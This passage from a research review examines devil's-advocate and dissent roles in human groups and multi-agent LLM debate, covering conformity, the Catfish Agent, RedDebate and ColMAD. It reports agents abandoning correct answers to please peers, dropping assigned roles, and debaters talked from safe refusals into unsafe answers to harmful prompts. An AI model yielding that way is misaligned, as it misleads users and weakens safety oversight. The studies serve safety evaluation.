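Dissent can also make it easier for other people to speak. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* describes the classic conformity experiments, in which people sometimes went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. A single dissenter substantially reduced this conformity. According to *Minority Influence Theory*, dissent prompts people to search for information and consider more options even when the dissenter is mistaken.

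Nemeth argues that the same objection works less well when it is assigned because everyone knows the dissenter is playing a role. A sincere dissenter shows courage and conviction, which makes the others consider that they may be wrong. They also have a reason to engage with her, because they might change her mind, whereas an assigned dissenter has to keep objecting whatever they say.

Human advocates without a script could do worse than the scripted ones in Nemeth's experiments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people struggle to argue for points they don't believe, and that their objections can be superficial. Their colleagues may also come to dislike them for constantly objecting.

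### An AI in the advocate's seat

If an AI takes the role, no human member has to face that dislike. Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried this with groups of people predicting risks. According to Han and Martelaro, the language model challenged the group's conclusions, people examined the information more carefully, and decisions could improve under the right conditions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, in which 414 people in groups of three worked on a hidden-profile hiring task in an online chat. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It didn't know the candidates' attributes. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. In each GPT-5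 condition, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

This gain is substantial, but it can't be credited to the devil's advocate, because most participants also received summaries and many received nudges. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may reflect better coordination. But members did reveal more private facts about the right candidate when GPT-5 addressed the whole group, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without help.

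Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied how an AI advocate affects a person who already disagrees. Each of their 24 groups had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one version, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. In another, the junior member could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

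Lee and colleagues expected this anonymity to make junior members feel safer. They took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The study measured how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether either version led to better decisions.

Some of the benefit of assigned dissent may not require an opponent. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students, each working alone, to improve their plans for a city website where residents report problems. Some reviewed their work, some followed written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and some faced objections from a GPT-4.1 agent. Both the written steps and the agent led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than review alone did. The agent introduced more conflicting perspectives than the written steps did, and students who worked with it generated and discarded more ideas.

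### What could carry over to language models

The benefits of structure are the most likely to carry over to AI agents because they don't depend on human motives. A protocol can require agents to examine an objection before they answer, as a committee procedure can. Breaking a consensus may also help, as it did in Hu's divided panels.

The gains in hidden-profile tasks depended on members knowing different things, a condition that many AI experiments don't meet. Copies of one model that receive the same question may reason differently from one run to the next, but they have no private facts for an objection to bring out. These findings should therefore apply best when agents read different documents, use different tools or run on different models.

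Satisfaction, dislike and fear of senior colleagues matter when people are in the discussion, but probably not in a group made up only of agents. Nemeth's explanation also relies on courage, which an agent has no obvious way to show because it risks nothing by disagreeing. It is harder to predict whether a known devil's advocate would make agents defend their original answers, as it did with people. Models have no reputation to protect, but they learned from text written by people who do, and Liang and colleagues worried that a confident model just repeats itself.

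In Nemeth's experiments, sincere and assigned dissent differed only in what participants believed about the speaker. The harness that runs AI agents can deliver an objection without revealing that it was assigned, which a committee chair usually can't do. If knowing that dissent was assigned makes it less effective, hiding the assignment should help, though it won't improve a weak argument.

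## Does a devil's advocate help a group of AI agents?

An agent with an opposing role has helped most on questions that the group usually gets wrong, especially when the other agents would have settled on an answer without discussing it. In other cases the gains are small or uncertain, and an opponent can talk agents out of good answers. Few researchers have tested the strict form of the role, in which the agent must object. Most have let the agent stay silent, limited it to one scripted line, or paired it with a supporter.

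### Writing the role

The instruction to disagree can be very short. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the harness shows the agent another agent's answer, followed by "You disagree with my answer." Like the prompt that Liang and colleagues gave their negative side, this fixes the agent's opinion before it has worked on the question. The skeptic in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) "challenges weak reasoning and searches for inconsistencies", but it is free to accept an answer if it finds no problems.

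A designer must also decide when the devil's advocate speaks. It can object on a fixed schedule, to every answer or in every round, or only when triggered by agreement that seems too easy. A trigger avoids challenges to well-supported answers, but some agent has to recognise when the group has agreed too easily, and that agent may run on the same model as the agents that agreed.

Models don't always keep to the role. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) simulated a constitutional debate in which two of six model families could not sustain an adversarial persona at all. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned agents to argue for a charitable or a critical reading of political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make the charitable advocate fail. Mistral Large dropped the role, and Claude Sonnet argued the opposite side. The critical advocate held up better, which is encouraging for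 the use of a devil's advocate. Still, researchers who don't check the transcripts may be testing an agent that never played its assigned role.

### The Catfish Agent

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an elaborate devil's advocate for medical exam questions, called the Catfish Agent. The name comes from the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving, and so alive. The agent is meant to counter "silent agreement", in which agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. This happened on 61% to 89% of hard questions in two existing multi-agent systems, MedAgents and MDAgents.

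A moderator agent first rates the difficulty of the question, which determines how freely the Catfish Agent can act:

- On a basic question, the moderator drafts an answer alone. The Catfish Agent reviews the reasoning and comments only if it finds a real problem.
- On an intermediate question, the moderator recruits several specialists and gives the Catfish Agent a specialty too. The specialists answer separately and then respond to one another over several rounds. The Catfish Agent looks for weak justifications, overlooked diagnoses and signs of silent agreement, and challenges the others when it finds them. The discussion can end early if two challenges in a row change nothing.
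- On an advanced question, several teams work in turn, each passing a report to the next. The Catfish Agent moves between teams and picks its own specialty, and team members have to answer its challenges.

The moderator always makes the final decision.

The Catfish Agent also adjusts its tone to the group. If the agents start to converge on thin evidence, it gently suggests thinking more broadly. If they reach a conclusion without good support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions. If they agree quickly and uncritically, it challenges them directly. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the other agents might ignore a weak objection, while one that was too strong could derail the discussion.

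In one of the paper's examples, a woman 28 weeks pregnant had a suspected blood clot in her lung. The moderator chose a CT scan. The Catfish Agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus, and proposed a scan of air and blood flow in the lungs instead. The moderator switched to that answer, which was correct. In another example, about saunas, the moderator kept a wrong answer despite the challenge. The Catfish Agent can also decline to intervene, so it is partly a critic and only partly a devil's advocate.

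The tests covered nine sets of hard medical questions. With o3-mini as the underlying model, the system averaged 45.2%, compared with 28.0% for o3-mini alone and 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1, the best single model. With GPT-4o, it averaged 32.8%, compared with 28.9% for AFlow, which searches automatically for a good workflow, 25.3% for self-consistency, 20.0% for MedAgents, and 16.1% for MDAgents. On three further sets of 50 questions about medical images, the system beat the next-best result by only one to three questions per set.

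These comparisons mix the effect of the Catfish Agent with the effects of the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues isolated its effect by removing or restricting the agent on the MedQA questions, using GPT-4o throughout.

| Version | Accuracy | Silent agreement on intermediate questions |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Catfish Agent advises the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
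| Catfish Agent joins the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Both, with one neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Both, with graded tone | 50% | 17.1% |

The scores are whole numbers, which suggests the test had about 100 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about five points. The overall gain of 14 points is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the five-point gain from graded tone could easily be chance. The versions with a Catfish Agent also generate more messages, and no version added a similar amount of discussion without opposition.

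It is less clear that silence caused the errors. Silent agreement accounted for 61.9% of MedAgents' errors on MedQA, but also 64.0% of all its answers, so silent answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. MDAgents' silent answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong, making up 68.1% of its errors and 61.0% of its answers.

The choice of questions probably also favoured the Catfish Agent. The benchmark's creators picked these hard subsets partly because models did badly on them, and without the Catfish Agent the group got 64% of the MedQA questions wrong. When a group has relatively few right answers to lose, almost any push to reconsider could raise its score. On the MMLU questions, which Wang and colleagues describe as simpler, their GPT-4o system scored 28.8%, well below AFlow's 38.4%.

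### A wrong dissenter can still help

A devil's advocate might help by making a good point, or just by breaking the group's unanimity. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came close to isolating the second effect by using a dissenter that was always wrong and gave no reasons.

The researchers adapted the classic conformity experiments. A model first answered a question alone. It then answered the question again in a dialogue, after up to nine scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. For factual questions, the researchers kept only those the model had answered correctly on its own, so every later error came from the dialogue. In one example, a model that had correctly named Peterhouse as Cambridge's oldest college switched to King's College after the other participants chose it.

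All the models conformed to some degree, and usually more as the majority grew. They were more likely to conform when they were less confident at the start. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. Its accuracy barely fell when the scripted participants gave varied wrong answers instead of the same one, so the dialogue format did not cause the conformity.

The researchers then added another participant, called a devil's advocate, that gave a different wrong answer. This clearly reduced conformity in Gemma2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which had conformed less to begin with. The devil's advocate worked about as well on questions of opinion, whereas an earlier study of people had found that dissent helped less on such questions.

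In a related test of Llama-3-8B, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question, and in one condition the prompt also contained a second wrong answer. Adding the second wrong answer raised accuracy from 74.8% to 87.6% for the version trained to follow instructions, and from 36.8% to 57.8% for the version without that training. The second answer apparently weakened the influence of the first.

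A group may not need a dissenter to get this benefit. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Llama-3-8B paid a lot of attention to the repeated answers in its input, so they replaced the repetitions with one statement that all earlier participants had chosen that answer. This also reduced conformity substantially. A harness could make the same change without running another agent.

Their design could only show the benefits of resistance, because on the factual questions the model started out right and the majority was always wrong. In a real group, an agent that resists the majority will sometimes be wrong, a problem Hu found hard to avoid. The safest conclusion is that a dissenter can protect a correct minority, even when the dissenter's own answer is wrong.

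### Devils and angels

In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) tried to make answers safer by strictly instructing one agent to oppose and balancing it with a supporter. They gave models prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and a separate model, LlamaGuard, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

In the devil–angel protocol, a debater responds to the prompt. The devil rejects the response whether or not it is safe, and the angel encourages it. The debater reads both and responds again, for three rounds in total. Asad and colleagues compared this protocol with one in which three models read and revise one another's responses. They also tried a Socratic questioner, which asks debaters for evidence, examples and clarification without taking a side.

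The experiments used two trios of small models. The first was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, so lower is better. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful content, while CoSafe contains indirect requests made over the course of a conversation.

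| Protocol | HarmBench, first trio | HarmBench, second trio | CoSafe, first trio | CoSafe, second trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Revising alone | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Peers, no roles | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Socratic questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

Adding a devil and an angel improved on discussion without roles in the first trio but not in the second. HarmBench contributed only 400 prompts, so the second trio's two-point deficit could be due to chance. The researchers didn't report results for a devil without an angel, so the effects of opposition and support can't be separated.

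The questioner did better than the devil and angel in all four comparisons. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was more capable than most of the debaters, but Asad and colleagues still saw improvements when they replaced it with a weaker open model. The questioner may have done better because a question doesn't commit anyone to a position. A debater can respond to a request for evidence by keeping a good answer or changing a bad one.

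An unconditional devil has a weakness here because it must object even when a debater refuses a dangerous request. In the first trio on HarmBench, the devil–angel protocol caused more changes from safe to unsafe responses than either alternative. Asad and colleagues see some value in these changes because they expose weaknesses that a single response would hide, and their full system stores lessons from such failures for later use. The changes are still a drawback for someone who needs a safe answer now.

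### How much opposition is best?

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) was the first attempt to find the right amount of opposition. GPT-3.5-Turbo agents debated the English translation of 200 Chinese sentences that contain a misleading word. One sentence literally reads "eat up an enemy division" but means "destroy an enemy division". The debaters' prompts included one of four instructions, which ranged from requiring full consensus on every point to allowing no consensus at all.

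Good translations required some disagreement, but the most hostile instruction, under which the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, didn't produce the best ones. Liang and colleagues speculated that constant disagreement made the debate more about winning than about finding the truth. The four instructions aren't clearly ordered by hostility, though. The default, "It's not necessary to fully agree", counts as more adversarial than an instruction that most of the debate should consist of disagreement. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one old model and one task.

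In the same experiments, with GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge preferred the negative side's translation in 124 cases and the affirmative side's in 67. Liang and colleagues think this happened because the first answer to a trick question tends to be wrong, so the opponent has something to correct. Opposition may therefore be more useful on such questions.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the question much more systematically in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They wrote eight instructions telling agents how agreeable to be, from least to most.

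| Level | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing |
| 2 | Be accurate but polite, and try to understand the other agent |
| 3 | Be accurate and diplomatic, and acknowledge other perspectives |
| 4 | Be supportive and informative, with reasonable accuracy |
| 5 | Look for common ground while staying generally accurate |
| 6 | Put affirming the others first, while trying to be accurate |
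| 7 | Make the others feel good about their ideas, correcting them gently |
| 8 | Please the others, even at the expense of accuracy |

Yao and colleagues call an agent at level 1 of the scale a troublemaker and one at level 8 a peacemaker. The troublemaker is an honest agent that doesn't care about pleasing others, and it has no instruction to oppose anyone. The scale therefore measures willingness to give way and doesn't include a devil's advocate.

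The agents ran on Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, or Llama-3.3-70B. They followed Du and colleagues' protocol for five rounds and answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA. The researchers tried every pairing of nine settings, which were the eight levels and one with no added instruction. This gave 45 pairings for two copies of one model, where order doesn't matter, and 81 for a Qwen agent with a Llama agent.

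They also gave disagreement collapse a precise definition. Let $D$ be the set of questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one is correct. Let $C$ be the questions in $D$ on which every agent is correct at the end. The disagreement collapse rate is

$$\text{DCR} = 1 - \frac{|C|}{|D|}.$$

If one agent says that Alice's average speed is 1.5 metres per second, the other says 2, and neither changes its answer, the result counts as a collapse even though they still disagree. The collapse rate therefore measures how often agents fail to agree on the correct answer, whether they gave in or kept their original answers. Without added instructions, the rate for pairs ranged from 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and from 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. It was lower for groups of three, at 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA.

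Agents that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA settings. Some of this correlation is expected, because the two measures partly count the same events. GPT-5-mini assigned the sycophancy scores by reading the dialogue and looking for agents that changed their answers to match others.

Yao and colleagues concluded that the best groups mix peacemakers and troublemakers, which keeps some tension while letting the debate progress. However, their own results for pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA offer little support for this conclusion.

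| Pair | Lowest pairing | No instruction | Highest pairing | No instruction, with a judge | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen–Qwen | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% | 86.65% | 85.50% |
| Qwen–Llama | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% | 86.49% | 85.50% |

The Qwen–Llama pair did best with two troublemakers, not with a mixture. For two Qwen agents, the best of the 45 pairings beat no instruction by a quarter of a point and was still worse than a single Qwen agent. The CommonsenseQA set has about 1,200 questions, so an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of

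$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1200}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about one percentage point. The whole spread between the best and worst Qwen pairings is 1.9 points. If 45 equally good pairings had independent errors of that size, their scores would typically span more than four points. The real errors weren't independent, because every pairing answered the same questions, but a spread this small can't identify a best pairing without repeated runs.

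Yao and colleagues also picked the best pairing using the same answers they scored it on, so the winner's score probably includes some luck. A fair test would choose the pairing on one set of questions and score it on another. This matters even more for their best evidence for a mixture, a group of one Llama and two Qwen agents that did best when a peacemaker worked with troublemakers. Adding a third agent greatly increases the number of combinations, which makes it more likely that one scores highest by luck.

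The evidence against very agreeable groups is better because it comes from a pattern across many pairings. Accuracy generally fell as the agents became more agreeable, and the Qwen pair did worst with two peacemakers. The effect may be larger on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between the best and worst pairings of Qwen with Llama was 5.9 points. Even so, adding a judge raised accuracy far more for both pairs in the table than any instruction to the debaters did. The judge's own agreeableness made little difference.

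Opposition also has less room to improve accuracy on CommonsenseQA than on the hard medical questions. A single Qwen agent already answers 85.5% of the questions correctly, so a group that starts from its answers has about six correct answers to lose for every wrong one to fix.

### Assigned dissent or different models?

People benefited more from a sincere dissenter than from an assigned one. Among AI agents, the nearest equivalent to sincere dissent is disagreement that arises because the agents run on different models. An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of dissent by comparing same-model and mixed-model groups, each with and without a devil's advocate.

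Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, came closest. They started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on 262 difficult mathematics problems under Du and colleagues' protocol, then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b. The new model answered honestly in one condition, and in the other had to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had prepared, without checking it or hedging.

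| Third agent | Changes of answer that ended wrong | Final accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 89% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, honest | 35% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b, told to defend a wrong answer | 90% | 22% |

Changes are counted after the first exchange, and accuracy is measured in the last of the five rounds. The different model was very useful when it argued for its own answer and harmful when it argued for an assigned falsehood. The pattern was the same but weaker with GPT-4.1 in place of Llama: 74% of changes ended in a wrong answer with a third copy, 59% with the honest outsider and 76% with the adversary. The honest outsider may have helped because its answers were more often right, not only because it was a different model, since gpt-oss-120b is a newer reasoning model and probably better at mathematics.

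An adversary that always defends a wrong answer is also harsher than a devil's advocate, which sometimes defends the right one. The experiment is most informative about cases where the group starts out correct, because a devil's advocate must then argue against the truth too. Nilayam and colleagues measured this harm using an adversary that ran on the same model as the other agents, which removed any difference in ability. They recorded the share of problems on which all honest agents began with the correct answer and at least one finished with a wrong one. For Llama, this share rose from 13.6% without an adversary to 30.8% with one. For GPT-4.1, it hardly changed on the mathematics problems (8.7% to 9.1%) but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science problems.

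The Llama adversary did less damage when the researchers replaced one of the two honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b, and the share fell to 6.1%. But mixing models doesn't guarantee lasting disagreement. According to the literature review in *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), an earlier study found that different models converged just as much on tasks with a correct answer.

Two of the other experiments each supply part of the missing comparison. Wang and colleagues added an opponent to a same-model group, which then gained 14 points on medical questions. Asad and colleagues gave opposing and supporting roles to mixed-model groups, and one trio improved but the other did not. Assigned dissent may well matter more when the agents share a model, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, their models, and whether the opponent could stay silent, and any of these could explain the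 different results.

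## Does a shared goal with protected disagreement beat both pure forms?

When agents looked for errors in another model's answers, a protocol that combined a shared goal with protected disagreement beat pure debate by a wide margin and pure collaboration by a narrow one. Some of its lead over debate arises because the protocol skips the debate when the agents already agree, and because the main score rewards a judge for reporting an error.

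The protocol is ColMAD, short for collaborative multi-agent debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) first tested it, mainly against pure debate, in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*. Chen and colleagues then expanded the work to compare ColMAD, single agents and both pure forms.

### How ColMAD works

Two debaters and a judge examine a response that some other model has written and decide whether it contains an error.

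1. Each debater reads the response alone and gives a verdict with its reasoning.
2. If the two verdicts match, the harness returns that verdict and there is no debate.
3. If they differ, each debater defends one verdict, normally for two rounds. In each round, both read the transcript and look for points that the other has missed.
4. The judge reads the transcript and chooses a verdict.

The prompt's stated goal is "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness." Under its instructions, a debater begins in private by writing two to four tests that would settle the question, such as whether the response breaks a stated requirement, and applying them to both sides. The debater then writes an argument for the judge that gives the results, quotes the relevant requirements, and states the opponent's strongest correct point. The debater must adopt that point or explain where it stops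 applying. The argument ends with one way it might be wrong (the self-audit), a verdict, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The harness checks each quotation against the source and marks the exact matches for the judge. This catches invented quotations but not accurate ones that a debater misinterprets. In one pure debate about a maths problem, a debater misread the task's requirements and told the judge that including the cost of a scooter was unnecessary. ColMAD relies on the tests and the other debater to expose such mistakes.

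The harness still assigns each debater a verdict to defend, and the judge's instructions describe two participants arguing for different answers. But a debater can concede a point, or even change its verdict, without failing at its task, and the judge still sees the original disagreement.

### The theoretical argument

Let $Y$ be the correct verdict, $X_0$ the debaters' first answers with their reasoning, and $M$ the messages they exchange. In ColMAD, debater $i$ writes the message $m_i$ that maximises

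$$u_i = I(Y; m_i \mid X_0, M_{\text{earlier}}).$$

This is the mutual information between the message and the correct verdict $Y$, which is the average amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who has read everything before it. The objectives of the two pure forms, winning over the judge and reaching agreement, don't include the correct verdict.

Let $R(Z)$ be the lowest error rate that a perfectly rational judge can achieve with information $Z$. A judge can always ignore a pure debate, so its error rate need not exceed $R(X_0)$. Chen and colleagues then suppose that the debaters can argue equally well for either side. Their messages look the same whichever side is right, so they carry no information, and the judge's error rate is exactly $R(X_0)$. Neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, and game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

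Pure collaboration loses information in a different way. Let $\Phi(M)$ be the part of the exchange that both agents accept. Discarding the rest can't tell the judge anything new, so $R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \ge R(X_0, M)$. In the example of Alice's hill, agent C's division of total distance by total time is the most useful message in the discussion. If the other two reject it and only the agreed points survive, the judge never sees it. Putting the three protocols together gives

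$$V_{\text{ColMAD}} \le R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \le R(X_0) = V_{\text{debate}},$$

where $V$ is the judge's error rate under each protocol.

This ranking depends heavily on which equilibria Chen and colleagues chose, because games with free messages often have several. They used the equilibrium with the highest error rate for pure debate and the one with the lowest for the other two protocols. The comparison leaves out the outcome where two agents who only want to agree settle on an answer without regard to the truth. The babbling result also fits best when nobody can check the messages. Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations were genuine, and they learned a lot from pure debate.

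One step of the proof also wrongly concludes that ColMAD strictly lowers the error rate whenever its messages carry any information. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a response contains an error, and a message will move this to either 70% or 90% with equal probability. The message is informative, but the judge says "error" in both cases and is wrong 20% of the time, as before. Only the weaker form of the ranking holds, in which ColMAD at its best is no worse than the others.

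A prompt also can't make a model maximise the objective in the formula, because an agent that doesn't know the correct verdict can't calculate how informative its message is. High mutual information doesn't require honesty, since a debater who always defended the wrong verdict would be perfectly informative to a judge who knew the debater did this. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, training debaters to maximise information gain. For now, the theory explains why the design might work, but only experiments can show whether it does.

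### Finding errors in GPT-4's answers

The main experiment used ReaLMistake, a benchmark that Kamoi, Das and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024). Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The GPT-4 part has 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. About 62% of these responses contain an error.

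Two quantities describe a detector. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall $R$ is the share of faulty responses that the detector flags. The F2 score combines them while giving more weight to recall, on the grounds that a missed error is worse than a false alarm:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

Across ten runs with different random seeds, ColMAD outscored pure debate by 12 to 37 points and pure collaboration by about 0.6 to 2.6 points. When its two models were about equally able, it beat the stronger one working alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points, but for one unequal pair it did worse than the stronger model. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the runs averages out the models' randomness, but it doesn't remove the luck of which 420 responses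 are in the benchmark. That luck could explain the smallest leads over pure collaboration, but the lead over pure debate is far too large for it to explain.

The choice of F2 matters a great deal here, because a detector that flagged every response would score about 89. Its recall would be perfect, and most responses contain an error. ColMAD's best average in the 2025 version was 86.3. Human experts averaged 89.4, about the same as flagging everything, although they were far better at telling good responses from bad ones. On Llama 2's responses, where errors are even more common, flagging everything would score about 95, and ColMAD scored at most 94.3.

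The table shows how many errors each method caught on the maths task, calculated from the published scores for the 2025 version's single run. The last column is Youden's $J$, the share of faulty responses flagged minus the share of good responses flagged. $J$ is 0 for any detector that guesses.

| Method | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms, of 53 | F2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 0.00 |
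| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 86 | 44 | 90.0 | 0.16 |
| These two, pure debate | 57 | 27 | 66.0 | 0.15 |
| These two, ColMAD | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 0.09 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 76 | 17 | 86.2 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 | 0.57 |
| These two, pure debate | 47 | 10 | 58.0 | 0.35 |
| These two, ColMAD | 82 | 17 | 91.7 | 0.62 |

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD scored 24 points higher than pure debate on F2 but was no better at separating faulty responses from good ones, as it flagged 135 of the 140 responses. The small differences in $J$ among these models could easily be due to chance. With the two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, the improvement looks real. ColMAD caught six more errors than QwQ alone with the same number of false alarms. Compared with pure debate, it caught 35 more errors and raised seven more false alarms.

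*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, had the same problem with F-scores. A reader pointed out that two judges who guess at random can get different F-scores just because one says "correct" more often. The researchers recalculated their results with Youden's $J$, and the main gains from debate remained. ColMAD's results need the same check for every task and pair.

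A detector can also flag a faulty response for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues compared the errors named by two agents, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, with those human annotators had identified in the maths problems. ColMAD named 44.1% of the errors about integer formats, compared with 38.2% for both pure debate and DeepSeek-R1 alone. It tied with DeepSeek-R1 alone in three of the five error categories and was ahead in the other two. Although its F2 score for this pair was 90, it named at most 58.3% of the errors in any category.

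### Why pure debate did so badly

ColMAD skips the debate when the agents agree, and the 2025 results suggest that this explains much of its lead. They include a baseline without discussion that returns the two agents' verdict if they agree and picks one of their verdicts at random if they disagree. The table shows average F2 scores. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Pure debate | Random pick | ColMAD |
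|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama | 57.3 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| Llama, GPT-4o-mini | 80.2 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral | 61.0 | 74.4 | 86.1 |
| Llama, Mistral | 74.2 | 73.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama, DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| QwQ, Mistral | 46.2 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 72.3 | 81.3 |

The random pick beat pure debate for seven of the eight pairs. For GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the random pick scored 54 points higher than pure debate, and ColMAD scored 57 points higher. ColMAD beat the random pick by 3 to 12 points. Part of this advantage may again come from a readiness to flag errors, since always flagging an error when the agents disagreed would probably also beat a random pick on F2.

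Pure debate did so badly partly because one agent had to argue against each verdict, even when both agents had originally been right. On the task about answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini working alone caught 68 of the 87 errors and DeepSeek-R1 working alone caught 47, so both must have caught at least 28 of the same errors. After a pure debate between them, the judge caught only 10 errors in total, missing at least 18 that both agents had found on their own.

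Skipping debates can help other protocols too. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) added a rule that skips the discussion when confidence in the first answer is high enough. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step commonsense questions, the rule raised the accuracy of two existing debate methods by about 3 points in their best cases, with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. It skipped 59.8% and 51.5% of the debates in those cases. Under any such rule, agents may agree on a wrong answer and never discuss it, so ColMAD protects only disagreement that already exists. A devil's advocate would be more useful when the agents agree on a wrong answer.

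The special instructions seem to matter less. Chen and colleagues removed the quotation checks, the stated confidence and the self-audit one after another, with Llama and GPT-4o-mini as debaters. The average F2 score fell only from 86.3 to 85.6. The average hides opposite effects on two of the tasks:

- On checking claims against evidence, the score fell from 89.0 to 84.1. More than half of the loss came with the removal of the self-audit.
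- On deciding whether questions have answers, the score rose from 79.7 to 82.8.

Quotations and structured checks may help when the agents are given the evidence, and may hinder them when the answer depends on information from a model's training. This is only a guess, because the differences are small.

### Changing the judge, the models and the budget

ColMAD was much less sensitive than pure debate to the choice of judge, at least between similar models. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama swapped roles, which changed both the judge and the first speaker, ColMAD's score stayed nearly the same, while pure debate's changed by 23 points.

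Chen and colleagues also tested two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters. ColMAD averaged 80.9 when a third copy judged and 74.4 when Mistral-7B, a weaker judge, replaced it. A single GPT-4o-mini agent scored 82.2, so the pair did worse than one agent under either judge. Pure debate scored 61.2 and 53.2 with the same two judges. The shared goal made debate less harmful here, but the group needed different models to improve on a single agent.

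Extra rounds made little difference to ColMAD, and rebuttals added little in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. If most of the useful information comes in the first exchange, a designer can leave out the later ones.

A ColMAD transcript averaged about 13,300 tokens, compared with 11,400 for pure debate and 6,600 to 9,500 for Du and colleagues' form of pure collaboration, depending on the task. Pure debate used nearly as many tokens as ColMAD and did far worse, so extra computation can't explain ColMAD's lead over it. Extra computation could explain some of ColMAD's much smaller lead over pure collaboration.

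Chen and colleagues report that ColMAD still brought "non-trivial improvements" over single-agent methods at a matched budget. This favours ColMAD, but a single agent has trouble making use of a larger budget in error detection. Kamoi and colleagues found that neither self-consistency nor a majority vote among several models improved error detection on this benchmark. ColMAD's advantage may therefore not extend to tasks such as mathematics, where repeated sampling works well.

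### Mathematics and harmful requests

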